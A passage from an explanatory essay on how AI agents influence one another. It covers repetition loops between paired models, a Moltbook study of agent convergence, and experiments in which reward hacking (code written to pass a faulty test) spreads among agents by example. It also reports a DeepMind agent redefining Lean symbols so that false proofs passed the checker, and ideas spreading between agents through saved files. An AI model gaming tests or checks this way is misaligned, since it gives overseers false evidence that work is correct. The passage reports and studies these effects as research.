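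The researchers started 50 conversations with opening sentences from encyclopedia entries, news articles, scientific papers, novels and another language model. By their own reading, 35 fell into repetition within the 25 turns. One began with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops and ended in a list of local places the speaker liked to visit. The other 15 did not loop, but some jumped to unrelated material such as computer code.

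Repetition can therefore arise between two separately trained models that nobody has taught to be agreeable. But this set-up made it especially likely, because each model saw only the other's latest message, of at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words). Once a message consisted of one repeated phrase, the next model had nothing else to continue.

Maiti and colleagues do not report a control in which one model continued its own text, so their experiment does not show that the loops required two models. Ko and Geiping cite earlier research in which a language model repeatedly paraphrased a text and ended up alternating between two versions, which suggests that one model may be enough.

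### Moltbook: a stable average without sameness

Pairs of models often end up repeating themselves, so a large group of them might converge on one conversation. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, gives some evidence on this. More than two million agents had registered by February 2026. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for signs that the agents were growing alike.

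When each post was represented as a list of numbers, the daily averages became almost identical after an initial burst of activity, but individual posts stayed very different from one another. These two results are compatible. Suppose half of each day's posts are at (0.3, 0.95) and the other half at (0.3, −0.95). Every daily average is then (0.3, 0), but two posts picked from different days have an average similarity of only 0.09, where 1 means the same direction.

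New words and phrases also kept appearing while old ones disappeared. To check whether clusters of posts were tightening, Li and colleagues compared each post with its ten closest neighbours from the same day. Posts grew more similar to their neighbours during the first three days, but not after that.

The lack of convergence may simply mean that the agents had little effect on each other. Li and colleagues tested for influence in several ways:

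- They split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half. The average content changed only modestly, least of all for the most active agents, and did not move towards the average for the whole network.
- They compared each batch of ten posts with the next batch. Agents did not move towards the posts that had received the most votes, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes.
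- They compared an agent's 20 posts before it commented on another agent's post with the 20 posts afterwards. The later posts were no closer to the one it had commented on, and posts that the agent had not commented on gave much the same result.

Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence" and attribute how each agent developed mainly to its underlying model or initial prompt. No lasting leaders emerged either, because the agents that attracted the most attention changed from day to day.

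These tests look at what agents posted, so they could miss a spiral within a long exchange of comments. A single comment may also have too little influence to show up in the next 20 posts. While each model in the paired experiments read little except its partner's messages and its own replies, Moltbook's agents had different prompts and new material to respond to, which may be enough to stop most of them from drifting together. Their steady turnover of vocabulary is a sign of variety but doesn't show that they were escalating, since posts could stay varied for years without becoming more complex.

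### Cheating by example

Agents that share a task can have a much stronger effect on each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. They had instructions to report any problem they could not complete as specified, and not to write code just to pass particular tests.

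Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record, which listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Much of the increase came from a sentence stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record but not the sentence.

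Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These teams produced their own records, so part of this gap may be due to some problems leading to more cheating than others. To rule this out, Vaid planted cheats in the record and changed one feature at a time. The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of these experiments.

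| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat with the label "accepted" | 96% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| A cheat without a label, and the same warning | 20% |

The label mattered, which suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that had been rejected. Vaid suggests the record also showed agents how to pass the tests, since a cheat was the only example of code that passed them all.

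The models differed widely in how often they cheated. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% when it contained one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setup.

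### How far the cheating spread

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. On the second problem, nobody cheated in 3,055 attempts, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

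The effect persisted within a conversation without any change to the weights. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. The influence was mostly in the text of the conversation. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if later models were trained on them.

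This escalation spreads by example, and curiosity plays no part in it. When one agent cheats, the next becomes more likely to cheat, and its cheating then serves as an example for others. The number of cheaters grows, but the results contain no evidence that the cheats became more sophisticated.

A group of 100 Google DeepMind agents came closer to that. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent working on proofs in Lean first found a small way around the checker, then noticed that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. The group soon had false solutions to all 34 remaining problems. The first agent did not need a rival or a novelty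 reward to find the bigger exploit, since passing the checker was reason enough to look for one.

Outside an experiment, it is often hard to tell how much agents influenced each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which cheating seemed to spread through a message board that the agents had found. But they probably found it only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted cheaters as well as creating new ones.

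Warnings seem to help against persuasion too. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents pass on through ordinary messages. Agents could also save these ideas in files, where they remained after the conversation was cleared. The ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

### What a test of curiosity would need

None of these experiments rewards novelty, so they don't test whether it drives language models to escalate. A researcher could add the reward by training the models between conversations. It would take less compute to have each model write several candidate messages per turn and send the one its partner predicted worst, which would select for surprise without changing any weights.

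The reward would have to avoid the noisy-TV problem, since a model could keep surprising its partner with random letters. A learning-progress reward would remove most of that incentive, but only if the partner learned during the experiment. It would also help if the models exchanged something a computer can check, such as short programs whose output the partner has to predict.

To separate curiosity from mutual adaptation, the researcher would need at least four conditions, with and without the novelty reward, each with a learning partner and with a frozen one. The researcher would measure success in each condition by the increase in difficulty for a separate solver that takes no part in training. The scores in the table are invented.

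| | Partner learns | Partner stays frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty reward | 20 | 8 |
| No novelty reward | 6 | 5 |

A learning partner adds 12 points with the curiosity reward and 1 point without it, so 11 points depend on having both. If the lower left score were also 20, escalation would require a learning partner but not curiosity. If the upper right score were 20, one curious model would be enough.

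The researcher would have to repeat this with several pairs of models, since Ko and Geiping's results suggest that each model has its own conversational habits. Each model should also face earlier versions of its partner, because two models that had only invented a private code, or were cycling through the same behaviors, could keep surprising each other without getting any better against those earlier versions.
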